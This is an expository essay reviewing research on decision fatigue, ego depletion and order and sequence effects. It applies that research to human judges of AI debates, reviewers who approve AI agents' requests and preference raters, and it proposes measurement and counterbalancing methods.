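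Depletion theory predicts that a depleted judge will take whichever option needs the least effort. In a debate, that is probably the answer the judge already favoured. The theory also predicts that depletion carries over between activities, so a judge who spends an hour holding back comments in a meeting will put less effort into the next verdict.

The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch for them. It predicts that judges will miss more faults as a run goes on, even when none of the decisions is hard. This is probably a smaller problem for a debate judge than for someone who checks an AI system's work alone. In a debate, one of the two arguments is always wrong, so errors are not rare, and an opponent tries to point them out.

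Time-on-task fatigue makes people slower and less consistent after a long stretch of the same work, and their mistakes show no systematic bias.

A drift to the default is weak evidence for depletion in particular, because a judge who is bored or wants to go home would drift in the same way.

### Depletion in the laboratory

Baumeister and colleagues introduced the idea in *Ego Depletion* (1998). In their best-known experiment, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to resist anything. In another, a task that demanded self-control made people more passive afterwards, which is closer to what a tired judge might do.

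In most later experiments, everyone did two tasks. The first demanded self-control from only half of the participants, and the researchers compared how the two halves did on the second. Hundreds of experiments reported a depletion effect, according to *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, but later analyses suggested that researchers had mostly published the successes. The paper's own analysis of another multi-laboratory project found no depletion effect.

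Martin Hagger led the first large replication aimed specifically at depletion, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). The effect across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that the first task had not depleted anyone. In the usual version, people spend several minutes crossing out every letter "e" on a page and then get a new rule to leave some of them alone, so they have to hold back a habit they have just formed. The replication skipped the first step and had people press a button when a word met the complicated rule. Baumeister and Vohs argued that this may be hard but gives people no impulse to override. The participants also said they found the task frustrating but not especially tiring.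 Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, made a similar objection.

This is a reasonable complaint about one procedure, although Baumeister and Vohs had approved it beforehand. They say they did so under pressure, after the organisers had ruled out their other suggestions. Their other argument, that two decades of positive results were too much to dismiss, is weaker because those results were themselves in doubt. In a commentary of the same title, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) note that their own meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, but that another team's correction for bias among small studies brought it close to zero.

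Baumeister and Vohs promised a new test with procedures they trusted, and Kathleen Vohs went on to lead one. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and each laboratory used one of two pairs:

- In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. Half then had to follow a new rule that broke the habit. Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen, and most of the figures were impossible.
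- In 16 laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, half of them without using the letters "a" or "n". Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The overall depletion effect was 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the moderate effect the researchers had specified in advance.

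The planned analysis left out 30% of the participants, mostly because they made too many errors on the letter task, were not native speakers of the laboratory's language or used their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. So there may be a small effect, and it seemed larger among people who reported feeling more tired.

The two pairs of tasks also help answer the objection that the manipulations were too weak. Writing without two common letters felt about three standard deviations more effortful than writing normally. Yet it made almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations) to results on the estimation questions, the task in either experiment closest to judging an argument. The only significant difference in the planned comparisons was that people who had followed the new letter rule gave up on the figures 27 seconds sooner, after about 16 and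 a half minutes.

These numbers become easier to interpret as verdicts. Suppose a fresh judge is right 70% of the time, and depletion lowers the quality of the judge's thinking by $d$ standard deviations. If that quality varies along a bell curve, with cumulative distribution $\Phi$, accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.70) - d\right).$$

The old estimate of 0.62 would reduce accuracy to 46%, worse than a coin toss. The 2021 estimate of 0.06 would reduce it to 68%, and the value at the top of that estimate's interval would reduce it to 65%.

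Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that even this test doesn't settle whether the effect exists. The test does at least make a large, general effect hard to believe. However, its demanding tasks lasted five to eight minutes and left people only slightly more tired than the easy ones. An overseer who has been reading debates for hours is in a different condition, so we need evidence from people at work.

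### Doctors and nurses late in a shift

Much of the research on decision fatigue at work comes from health care, which supplied 13 of the 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*. A well-known early finding is that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. The usual explanation, given in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, is that a prescription is the easy option because it satisfies the patient and keeps the appointment short. Surgeons at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

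These studies mostly compare early patients with late ones, and the two groups may differ. Routine check-ups may fill the morning weeks in advance, so someone who wakes up with a sore throat gets an afternoon appointment. Antibiotic prescriptions would then rise through the day even if the doctor never tired.

It is also unclear how decision fatigue should change what doctors prescribe. Researchers have taken it as a sign of fatigue when doctors prescribe more opioids later in the day, and also when they prescribe fewer painkillers on night shifts. If a change in either direction counts as support, almost any pattern would fit the theory.

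Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to avoid both problems. Two of the four researchers had worked on the surgery study, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately", and take about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours.

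Before getting the data, the researchers committed to two predictions. Tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for a given kind of complaint, and would give higher ratings on average, because sending someone to a doctor is safer than asking more questions.

The first prediction comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the mental effort of getting it. In a debate with two answers, a simplified version is

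$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = b + \frac{v}{c},$$

where $b$ is the judge's initial leaning, $v$ is how much it matters to get the answer right, and $c$ is the cost of thinking. Tiredness raises $c$, so the evidence counts for less and the initial leaning for more.

Suppose $v$ is 1 and tiredness raises $c$ from 0.5 to 2. The accuracy of a judge who starts out 60% in favour of the right answer falls from 92% to 71%. If the judge starts out 60% in favour of the wrong answer, accuracy falls from 83% to 52%. On this theory, tiredness reduces accuracy most when the judge's first opinion is wrong, which is when debate is most needed.

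Andersson and colleagues made two comparisons. The first compared morning and afternoon nurses in the early afternoon, when their shifts overlap. By then the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, in an order that nobody chose, so any difference in their ratings could not come from the time of day or the kind of patient who calls at that hour. The second compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, within runs of closely spaced calls.

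The table shows how the tired nurses differed from the fresh ones. Odds ratios above 1 and positive shifts are what decision fatigue predicts.

| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Average urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

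Nurses near the end of their shift gave their usual rating about 50% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had just started. Before breaks, both differences were in the opposite direction from what fatigue would predict. The study covered 231,076 calls, but these comparisons use between 2,779 and 9,648 of them, which is why the intervals are not narrower.

Nurses gave the highest rating to 15% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19% at six in the evening and 21% at midnight. Ordinary clinics are closed in the evening, and the people who ring at midnight probably include more who can't wait, so a researcher who used time of day as a measure of tiredness could easily have mistaken this rise for decision fatigue.

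The intervals in the table rule out anything like the change in the surgery study but leave room for a small drift. They are a better guide than the ratios Andersson and colleagues report, which put the data in all four tests at more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under decision fatigue. Those ratios overstate the strength of the evidence because they depend on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows, and theirs treated a change of ten levels as unremarkable on a five-level scale. If the hypothesis instead allows effects of around a tenth of a standard deviation, the urgency ratings favour fatigue by roughly 2.5 to 1 in the shift comparison and count against it by roughly 7 to 1 in the break comparison.

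The study could also detect only drift, because nobody knew which ratings were correct. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, their average rating would stay the same, and they would give their usual rating slightly less often, as they did before breaks. Time-on-task fatigue could therefore be present in these data without contradicting either null result.

Financial analysts' forecasts can be checked for accuracy. *An integrative review* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts became less accurate, and relied more on rules of thumb, after issuing many forecasts in a day. But analysts have some choice about which companies to deal with first, and may leave the ones they understand least until last, which could also explain the drop in accuracy.

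The nurses are fairly comparable to debate judges in time per decision, since a call lasts about eight minutes and the judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes per debate. But nurses have training, software that guides their questions, and a worried person on the line. Someone paid per verdict to read transcripts has less reason to stay careful.

### People who review AI output

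Much of the concern about reviewers involves people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask permission along the way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking to approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue more broadly that oversight weakens the abilities it depends on.

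Some approval fatigue may have little to do with tiredness. A user who has approved 100 harmless requests has good evidence that the next one is harmless too, and might approve it just as quickly after a night's sleep. An experimenter could separate tiredness from habit by showing the same dangerous request early to some users and late to others, and by varying how many of the earlier requests were dangerous. Tiredness would be the better explanation if only the number of earlier requests mattered, and habit would be the better one if users stayed alert whenever some of those requests had been dangerous.

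The vigilance decrement is a more serious worry here than in debates, and ordinary accuracy figures can hide it. Suppose 2% of the outputs a reviewer checks are faulty, and the reviewer never rejects a good one. If the reviewer catches 90% of the faults early in the session and 60% late in it, overall accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 99.2%, even though four times as many faults get through.

An organisation can measure this by planting known faults. About 30 early in the run and 30 late would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch. But planting that many makes faults less rare, and a reviewer who finds one every few minutes may stay more alert than usual, so the test could miss the decline it was meant to find.

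Other common measures are ambiguous without planted faults. The table shows what each explanation would predict late in a session.

| Explanation | Time per item | Agreement between reviewers | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Shorter | Higher if they share a default, otherwise lower | Fewer if the default is to approve |
| Vigilance decrement | Little change | Little change, because faults are rare | Fewer |
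| Time-on-task fatigue | Longer | Lower | Fewer |

Agreement between reviewers is the most misleading of these measures. Two tired reviewers who both pick the longer answer will agree more than two fresh reviewers who think about their choices, yet managers often treat agreement as a sign of quality. Shorter decision times are also hard to interpret, because people speed up with practice as well as when they are tired.

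Some researchers have started to design systems that account for reviewer fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system that decides whether an AI model or a human expert should classify each image. The system tracks how many images the expert has already classified and sends fewer when it predicts fatigue. It was more accurate than earlier methods that assume the human never tires.

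The expert in these experiments was a simulation, however. Its accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then falls along the curve

$$w(n) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(n - m)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images so far, $m$ is the point where accuracy is halfway down, and $k$ sets how steep the fall is. In one version, the expert starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. Zhang and colleagues based the shape on psychological research, but the size of the fall is an assumption. Their results show that it pays to plan around a decline of that kind if there is one.

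If real reviewers decline by only a few points, such a system would help little. It would also be an odd remedy for oversight, because it lets the AI decide more cases when the overseer is tired. That makes sense for sorting images, where the AI is often right, but less sense when the human is there because nobody is sure the AI can be trusted.

### When many raters tire in the same way

Developers often train AI models on the preferences of thousands of paid raters, who compare two answers and choose the better one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why the effects of tiredness might not cancel out across so many people. The paper proposes a hypothesis and ways to test it, but contains no measurements of raters. It is mainly about distress, for instance among people who read about violence and self-harm all day, but the argument applies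 equally to tiredness.

Let $p_0$ be the chance that a rater in a normal state prefers the first answer, and suppose that a worn-down state changes it by $\delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the ratings come from people in that state, the average preference is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If tiredness affects 20% of ratings and shifts them by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. Adding more raters will not reduce this error, even if they have never met and tire at different times, because tiredness shifts all their ratings in the same direction and the errors don't cancel out.

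Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material may also be worn down at the same time. That does not change the 3 points, but it does make them harder to detect. If raters work in groups of $g$ and their judgments within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ raters give only as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose for illustration, 1,000 raters are worth about 48. The margin of error on a preference near 50% goes from about 3 points to about 14, and a 3-point bias disappears inside it.

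Training can then enlarge the bias. If the average preference moves from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits it exactly will score the favoured answer about 0.12 higher than the other. In the ideal case, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the favoured answer instead of the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

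Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for drift in the ratings. This needs only timestamps and a way to tell raters apart, which companies that collect ratings often already have. Their hypothesis loses support if each rater's preferences stay the same over a session after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Drift would not show that late ratings are worse, since raters may also learn as they go.

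## Grant panels, exam marking and contests: position in the queue

Grant reviewers, examiners and contest juries judge many cases in a row, as a regular judge of AI debates would. In some of these settings the order was random or largely unrelated to quality, which avoids the main problem with the parole data. A case's position usually affected its score, but not always in the same direction. Experts at a Beijing innovation fund were harshest on the first proposal they read, while graders at an American university were slightly more generous at the start of the pile.

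Most of this research concerns people who score one case at a time, so only some of it applies to a judge who chooses between two arguments.

### How funders order proposals

Public funders often sort proposals before a panel meets. At the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), a US government funder, staff use reviewers' average initial scores to choose which applications the full panel will discuss, according to IES's *Application Review Detail* (2021). Staff also set the order of discussion, and applications on the same topic are grouped, according to IES's *Panel Meeting* (2021).

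Some panels discuss the highest-scoring proposal first and work down. In Health Research Alliance's *Listserv Responses* (2023), a discussion among research funders, one member asked whether anyone had tried a random order instead. A training course had recommended it to avoid confirmation bias, since a panel that knows it has reached the bottom of the ranking may look for reasons to reject. But a random order would not necessarily hide the ranking. *Preliminary Score Matrix*, a help page from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a screen where reviewers can sort applications by average preliminary score.

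When a panel works down a ranking, late proposals will do badly even if order has no effect at all, because reviewers already thought they were weaker. Comparing each proposal's final score with its preliminary one doesn't solve the problem. Preliminary scores are partly luck, so very high ones tend to fall on a second look and very low ones tend to rise. If $m$ is the average score and $r$ is the share of a proposal's distance from the average that reflects real quality, a proposal with preliminary score $s$ has an expected final score of

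$$m + r\,(s-m).$$

Suppose the average score is 60 out of 100 and $r$ is 0.5. On average, a proposal that starts at 80 will end up at 70, and one that starts at 40 will end up at 50. Because the panel discusses the higher-scoring proposal early and the lower-scoring one late, a late slot would appear to be worth 20 points more than an early one.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review, Boudreau notes that little research has tested cause and effect in the field.

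### The first proposal at a Beijing fund

In *Good to Go First?*, Bian, Greenberg and colleagues (2021) studied grant proposals to the Beijing Innofund, which awards young technology companies between 200,000 and 1 million yuan. According to HKU Business School's summary of the study, *After you. No, really*, software assigned each proposal to five experts, who worked alone and marked it out of 100. The companies gave no presentations, so applicants' nerves could not affect the marks.

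Bian and colleagues found that, across 2,938 proposals and 400 experts, the first proposal an expert read got a mark more than 8% lower than later ones. The same proposal might come first for one expert and twentieth for another, so they could compare its marks at different positions and rule out that weaker proposals simply came first.

Bian and colleagues also express the penalty in terms of company size. A company reviewed first needed total assets in the top tenth to get the same mark as a later company with assets in the bottom tenth. If assets have little influence on the marks, even a modest penalty would equal the effect of a large difference in assets. The summary from HKU Business School describes this as a comparison of top-tenth and bottom-tenth scores, which would be a much larger effect.

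The effect on funding was probably smaller than the effect on individual marks. The fund adds up the five marks, so if one of them is 8% too low, the total falls by about 1.6%. Only about one proposal in seven was first in any expert's queue. A company just above the cut-off could still lose the grant because of a 1.6% drop.

Bian and colleagues attribute the penalty on the first proposal to calibration. An expert who hasn't yet seen the other proposals avoids extreme marks, and because few proposals will win, the cautious mark is a low one. Fatigue can't explain the penalty, since it falls on the first proposal an expert marks. Experts with a background in venture capital, who were used to stronger companies, gave lower marks throughout and were particularly hard on their first proposal.

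### List order and attention

Position can also affect which cases get any attention. Referees for computer science conferences often bid for the papers they would like to review, using a list of titles and abstracts in order of submission. Cabanac and Preuss (2013), in *Capitalizing on Order Effects in the Bids of Peer-Reviewed Conferences*, analysed 157,332 bids on 7,351 papers at 42 conferences. At 33 of these conferences, papers further down the list tended to get fewer bids.

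The order was not random. Authors who submit early may be better organised than those who submit at the last minute, or may write on different subjects. Cabanac and Preuss argue that quality could not have influenced the bids because referees saw only titles and abstracts, but a clear abstract is a sign of quality.

More than half of the bids were negative, meaning the referee either didn't want the paper or had a conflict of interest. If the counts include these bids, as they seem to, the decline means that referees responded less to later papers, not that they liked them less. They probably stopped reading the list once they had found enough papers, since a typical referee bid on only 12.

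Fewer bids can still affect a paper's chances. Referees who had bid on a paper were more confident in their reviews, and confident referees gave more of the very high and very low marks. About 42% of reviews came from referees who had not bid on the paper. An overseer who picks debates from a long list might likewise neglect the ones at the bottom, but one who must judge every debate in turn could not.

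### Ten million grades in alphabetical order

Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied grading at a large American university between 2014 and 2022. The university used Canvas, a course management system that by default shows graders students' work in alphabetical order by surname. After cleaning the data, they had about 10 million human grades for their main analysis.

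Work that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. This comparison adjusts for the students' earlier grades and many other characteristics, and the decline also appeared when graders did not mark in alphabetical order. But graders who mark out of order may leave the most difficult or incomplete work until last, which would produce a decline without any change in their standards.

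Pei and colleagues ordered the work by the time of the last change to each grade, so if a grader revised a grade after a student complained, that work counted as graded late. This could partly explain why late-graded work attracted more complaints, a pattern they take as evidence that the grading had become less accurate.

Surnames provide a better test. When graders worked from A to Z, students with surnames from U to Z scored slightly lower than they did when the order was roughly random, and students with surnames from A to E scored slightly higher. When graders worked from Z to A, the pattern reversed. If students at the end of the alphabet were weaker, or if graders disliked unfamiliar surnames, the gap would not change direction with the grading order.

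The surname effect is small. KQED's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades*, a news report on a later draft, reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between students at the two ends of the alphabet. The text of the 2023 draft reports that alphabetical grading moved scores by about 0.15 standard deviations at each end, but its graph shows changes of less than 0.02. The graph is almost certainly right, because the figures in the text would put the two ends about 0.3 standard deviations apart, more than the whole difference between the first ten pieces of work and the 50th to 60th.

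Even the figure of 0.2 standard deviations for late grading may be too high. In a class of 30 graded from A to Z, students at the two ends of the alphabet are roughly 20 places apart. If scores fell steadily by 0.2 standard deviations over 50 places, these students' scores would differ by about 0.08. The gap in the graph appears to be less than 0.04, so some of the 0.2 decline probably comes from which pieces of work graders left until last or went back to.

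It isn't clear why graders become harsher. They might get tired, hold back after a run of high grades, or start out too generous and correct themselves. Comments on work graded later were more negative and less polite even when the scores were the same, which fits a tired or irritable grader better than one whose judgment is improving. Several smaller studies found no consistent relationship between order and grades.

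Being scored first helped in this study and hurt in Beijing, although people were scoring written work in both. One possible reason is that people who have not yet settled on a standard start with what they expect. They expect to reject most proposals in a competition with few winners, and they expect most students to do well in a university course. If so, the bias at the start of a debate judge's session would depend on what the judge expects from the debaters.

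### Contests and the direction of comparison

In live contests, position can change the performance as well as the judging. A skater who goes first may be more nervous, and one who goes last has seen what the others did. Even with a random draw, researchers can tell only that a late slot helps, not how much of the benefit comes from the performance and how much from the judging.

HKU Business School cites a figure skating study, probably Wändi Bruine de Bruin's 2006 analysis, in which skaters who performed late in the first round received better scores in both rounds. The second-round result may not be a separate effect, because a good first-round score could raise the judges' expectations or give the skater a better starting position.

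An earlier experiment by Bruine de Bruin and Gideon Keren suggests how judges might create a late advantage. As Cabanac and Preuss describe it, people who see option A and then option B are more likely to comment on the good features of B that A lacked than people who see B first. They don't go back to check which of A's strengths B lacks. A skater with an unusual jump therefore gets more credit for it if the previous skater didn't have one.

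By the same reasoning, an option's unusual faults should stand out more when it comes second. Li and Epley (2009) found a pattern like this with items such as paintings, jellybeans and audition clips. People tended to choose later items when the options were generally desirable and earlier ones when they were undesirable.

Expertise may also change the effect of order. In a wine-tasting experiment by Mantonakis and others, members of the public tended to choose wines they had tasted early, while experts tended to choose later ones. Because participants chose between wines instead of scoring them, the experiment is closer to debate than most of the evidence from contests. However, a debate judge can usually reread the first argument, while the tasters had to compare the wines from memory.

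### The influence of the previous decision

A case may also do better or worse because of the one just before it. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, describe research by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) on American asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. After adjusting for the quality of the cases, Chen and colleagues found that all three groups tended to alternate their decisions. For example, an umpire who had just called a strike was less likely to call the next pitch a strike.

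Chen and colleagues think the decision makers expected too much alternation. People know that a coin lands heads half the time and wrongly conclude that tails is due after heads, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Similarly, a loan officer who has just approved a good application may expect the next one to be worse, even before reading it.

This expectation should mainly affect close cases. Suppose half of all applications are good, but after approving one, a loan officer thinks the next has only a 45% chance of being good. The officer's starting odds are then $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$ instead of 1. The officer will still approve the application if its evidence favours approval by more than $1/0.82$, or about 1.22 to 1, so the previous decision changes the outcome only when the evidence favours approval by less than that.

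A contrast effect can produce the same alternation, but it depends on how good the previous case was, whereas the gambler's fallacy depends on the previous decision, however narrow it was. A researcher could tell them apart by comparing cases that follow a narrow approval with cases that follow an easy one. If contrast is responsible, cases that follow an easy approval should do worse.

Decision makers may also keep an informal quota, such as approving about half the cases each day. Or they may still be learning what a typical case looks like, and if so, the effect should fade with practice.

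### Research proposals inside a company

Criscuolo and colleagues tested for alternation in a panel of five directors who funded research projects at a large professional services firm. The panel's secretary ordered the proposals without regard to merit, grouping them by practice area and then sorting each group by surname, by application number or at random. In 588 decisions, a project that followed a funded one received 23% less of the money it had asked for, according to the main statistical model.

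The difference is smaller in the raw data. The correlations that Criscuolo and colleagues report imply that projects after a funded one received about 6 percentage points less of their requested money, when the average award was 55% of the request. The adjustments might reveal an effect that differences between meetings had hidden, but a result that depends this much on adjustments needs confirmation from another panel.

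Grouping the proposals also made the order less random than it sounds. If the panel had just funded a bridge project, the next proposal might also be about bridges, and the directors could have felt that bridges had received enough. Better projects also tended to follow funded ones, but this would make the alternation harder to find. A tight budget is an unlikely explanation because the firm usually struggled to spend the money it had set aside.

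The effect grew during a meeting, and the reduction after a funded project reached 55% towards the end. Criscuolo and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, but that explanation seems not to fit their statistical model. In the model, projects that followed a refusal did better as the meeting went on, while those that followed a funded project did about equally well throughout. A tired panel that falls back on refusing would become less generous. Position by itself had no clear effect on funding.

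### MBA interviews and the daily quota

In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) analysed 9,323 admission interviews at an American business school, where 31 interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored each from 1 to 5. For every extra point in the average score an interviewer had given earlier that day, the next applicant scored about 0.1 points lower.

An applicant who followed an unusually strong group (one standard deviation above average) lost about 0.075 points. To make up for this, the applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard business school admission test, or 23 more months of work experience. The estimated effect was negative for 17 of the 18 interviewers with enough data to test separately.

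Simonsohn and Gino call the cause "narrow bracketing". An interviewer who expects to recommend about half of all applicants tries to recommend about half of each day's applicants, even though one day's group may be stronger by chance. This habit should affect decisions most near the end of the day, when little time is left to correct an uneven total, and the effect did grow as the day went on. Narrow bracketing, rather than fatigue, could also explain why the effect grew in the company panel.

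The order of interviews was not randomized, but Simonsohn and Gino found no sign that strong applicants tended to follow weak ones. Earlier interview scores did not predict the next applicant's GMAT result or work experience. The researchers also shuffled the interviews 100 times to check that their method didn't create a negative relationship by itself, and the average effect almost disappeared.

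Simonsohn and Gino were less successful in ruling out contrast effects. Interviewers also scored specific qualities, such as communication and teamwork, and Simonsohn and Gino reasoned that contrast should affect these scores at least as much as the overall score. None of the effects on these scores was statistically significant. But the estimate for their average was −0.051, more than half of the −0.088 for the overall score in the most complete model, so the test could have missed a contrast effect.

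The data also came through Gino, who has since faced accusations of data tampering in other papers. Simonsohn reported on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's co-authors describe the origins of their shared data, that he had found no sign of tampering in the files for this study. But he had not finished checking them, and the admissions office could no longer access the original records.

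### When decisions repeat instead of alternating

A decision can also pull the next one towards it, an effect psychologists call *assimilation*. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019), cited by Criscuolo and colleagues, found that jury verdicts in nineteenth-century England tended to resemble the one before. The Israeli parole rulings showed the same pattern, perhaps because similar cases came one after another.

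According to Simonsohn and Gino, which effect occurs depends partly on whether people look for similarities or differences between cases, and on how extreme the earlier cases were. This makes it hard to predict what a debate judge would do. A judge might treat two consecutive debates about vaccines alike, but if one advisor gave a brilliant explanation in the first, the judge might mainly notice what the second debate lacks.

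### From scoring one case to choosing between two arguments

A general drift in generosity should not change who wins a debate. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be how convincing the judge finds the two arguments, and let $g$ be the judge's generosity at the time. The judge chooses A if

$$q_A + g > q_B + g,$$

and $g$ cancels. A judge who becomes stricter throughout the afternoon, like the university graders, is equally strict with both sides.

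Reading one argument slightly later than the other makes almost no difference to its score. If scores fall by 0.2 standard deviations over 50 items, the second argument in a pair loses only 0.004 standard deviations. The Beijing penalty could matter more, because it applies to the first item. A judge who scores each argument separately might be too harsh on the opening argument of the day's first debate.

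Generosity matters much more in consultancy, where the judge accepts or rejects a single AI's answer. A judge who becomes stricter will reject more answers, including correct ones. Generosity also matters if developers use the judge's confidence as a reward instead of just recording the winner.

The direction of comparison applies directly when a judge chooses between two arguments, but it concerns the order of the arguments within a case rather than the case's place in the queue. If the judge pays more attention to what the second argument adds, a strong new point should help the second debater, and an obvious mistake should hurt the second debater more than it would have hurt the first.

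Alternation could also favour one side. Let $h$ be the judge's lean towards side A because of earlier verdicts. The judge then chooses A if

$$q_A - q_B + h > 0,$$

and nothing cancels $h$. After choosing the first speaker three times in a row, a judge might feel that the second speaker is due to win. If the same two AI systems appear in every debate, the judge might instead feel that one of the systems is due. With assimilation, $h$ would have the opposite sign, and the judge would keep favouring the side or system that won last time.

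None of these studies measured $h$ in debates, but an organisation could estimate it from its records if it shuffles the cases and randomly decides which side speaks first. If a judge chooses the first speaker in a share $w$ of debates, and earlier verdicts have no influence, two verdicts in a row should favour the same position

$$w^2 + (1-w)^2$$

of the time. For a judge who chooses the first speaker 60% of the time, that is 52%. A lower share of repeats would suggest alternation, and a higher one would suggest assimilation. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 800 pairs of consecutive verdicts, so the organisation would probably have to combine results from many judges, after calculating the expected share separately for each.

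## Counterbalancing the order of arguments

Counterbalancing means presenting each order of the two arguments equally often. It is probably the best first remedy for order effects within a case, because it works whether judges favour the first argument or the second, and there is evidence of both. But it evens out order effects only across many debates. Each judge still reads a debate in one order, so the verdict is as biased as before. Correcting the result of a single debate takes several readings, some in each order.

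### How to assign the order

An organisation that runs debates could assign the order in four steps:

1. Make a list in which each system speaks first in exactly half of the debates, and shuffle it. Do this separately for each subject, so that one system doesn't open all the medical debates.
2. Where the format allows, take the next order from the list only after both debaters have finished writing, so that neither can write for a particular position.
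3. If several judges read the same debate, give each order to half of them.
4. Log which order each judge read, together with the verdict.

Assigning the speaking order from a shuffled list, in which each system goes first in half the debates, is better than tossing a coin for each debate. In 100 tosses, one system could speak first 60 times. If judges chose the first speaker 70% of the time, that imbalance alone would raise the system's win rate from 50% to 54%.

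The log matters because "the first argument" refers to a different argument depending on the order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a short program for AI judges that picks an order at random, records whether it swapped the answers, and translates the verdict back to the original labels. Without the last step, about half of the verdicts would be credited to the wrong answer.

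Even if debaters alternate who goes first within a debate, the organisation would still need to choose at random who starts. In the AI panels that Carro and colleagues tested, the judges discussed each debate before their final verdicts, and the transcript listed their first-round comments in one order and their second-round comments in reverse, so every judge had the same average position. With two debaters and two rounds, this method gives the sequence A, B, B, A, so A speaks both first and last. If judges give extra weight to the beginning and the end, A gets both advantages.

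These steps work for simultaneous debates. A finished sequential debate wouldn't make sense with its speeches swapped, so counterbalancing the order requires a second debate in which the systems exchange speaking positions.

### The average and the single verdict

Let $a$ be the judges' accuracy when the true side speaks first, and $b$ their accuracy when it speaks second. If each order is equally common, average accuracy is

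$$\frac{a+b}{2},$$

and the order effect, meaning how far each order moves accuracy from that average, is

$$\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

In the plain debates of Liu and colleagues, $a = 75\%$ and $b = 32\%$. These figures come from few readers and four stories, so they are only an illustration. Average accuracy is 53.5%, and the order effect is 21.5 points in either direction.

Suppose system A always speaks first. Judges are then right 75% of the time when A defends the truth and 32% of the time when B does. Counterbalancing the order makes both figures 53.5%, so neither system gains from its position on average. But a judge who reads the true side second still has only a 32% chance of being right.

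The log can at least show how much to trust each verdict. If the true side is equally likely to speak first or second, a verdict for the first speaker is right with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+(1-b)} = \frac{0.75}{1.43} \approx 52\%,$$

and a verdict for the second speaker is right with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-a)} = \frac{0.32}{0.57} \approx 56\%.$$

A verdict for the second speaker is slightly better evidence because the judge reached it despite a tendency to favour the first.

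### Larger panels magnify the bias

When order has a strong effect and all judges read the arguments in the same order, adding judges increases the bias without making the verdict more reliable. With 11 independent judges and a majority vote, the panel is right 97% of the time when the true side speaks first and 10% when it speaks second. That averages 53%, no better than a single judge. The panel chooses the first speaker in about 93% of debates, compared with about 72% for a single judge.

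Now suppose that six judges read the true side first and five read it second. Let $X$ be the number of correct votes among the six and $Y$ the number among the five. The chance of a correct majority is

$$P(X+Y \ge 6) = \sum_{x=1}^{6} P(X=x)\,P(Y \ge 6-x),$$

which comes to 66.1%. If five read the true side first and six read it second, the chance is 54.5%. The average is 60.3%, and the gap between the two arrangements is 12 points instead of 86.

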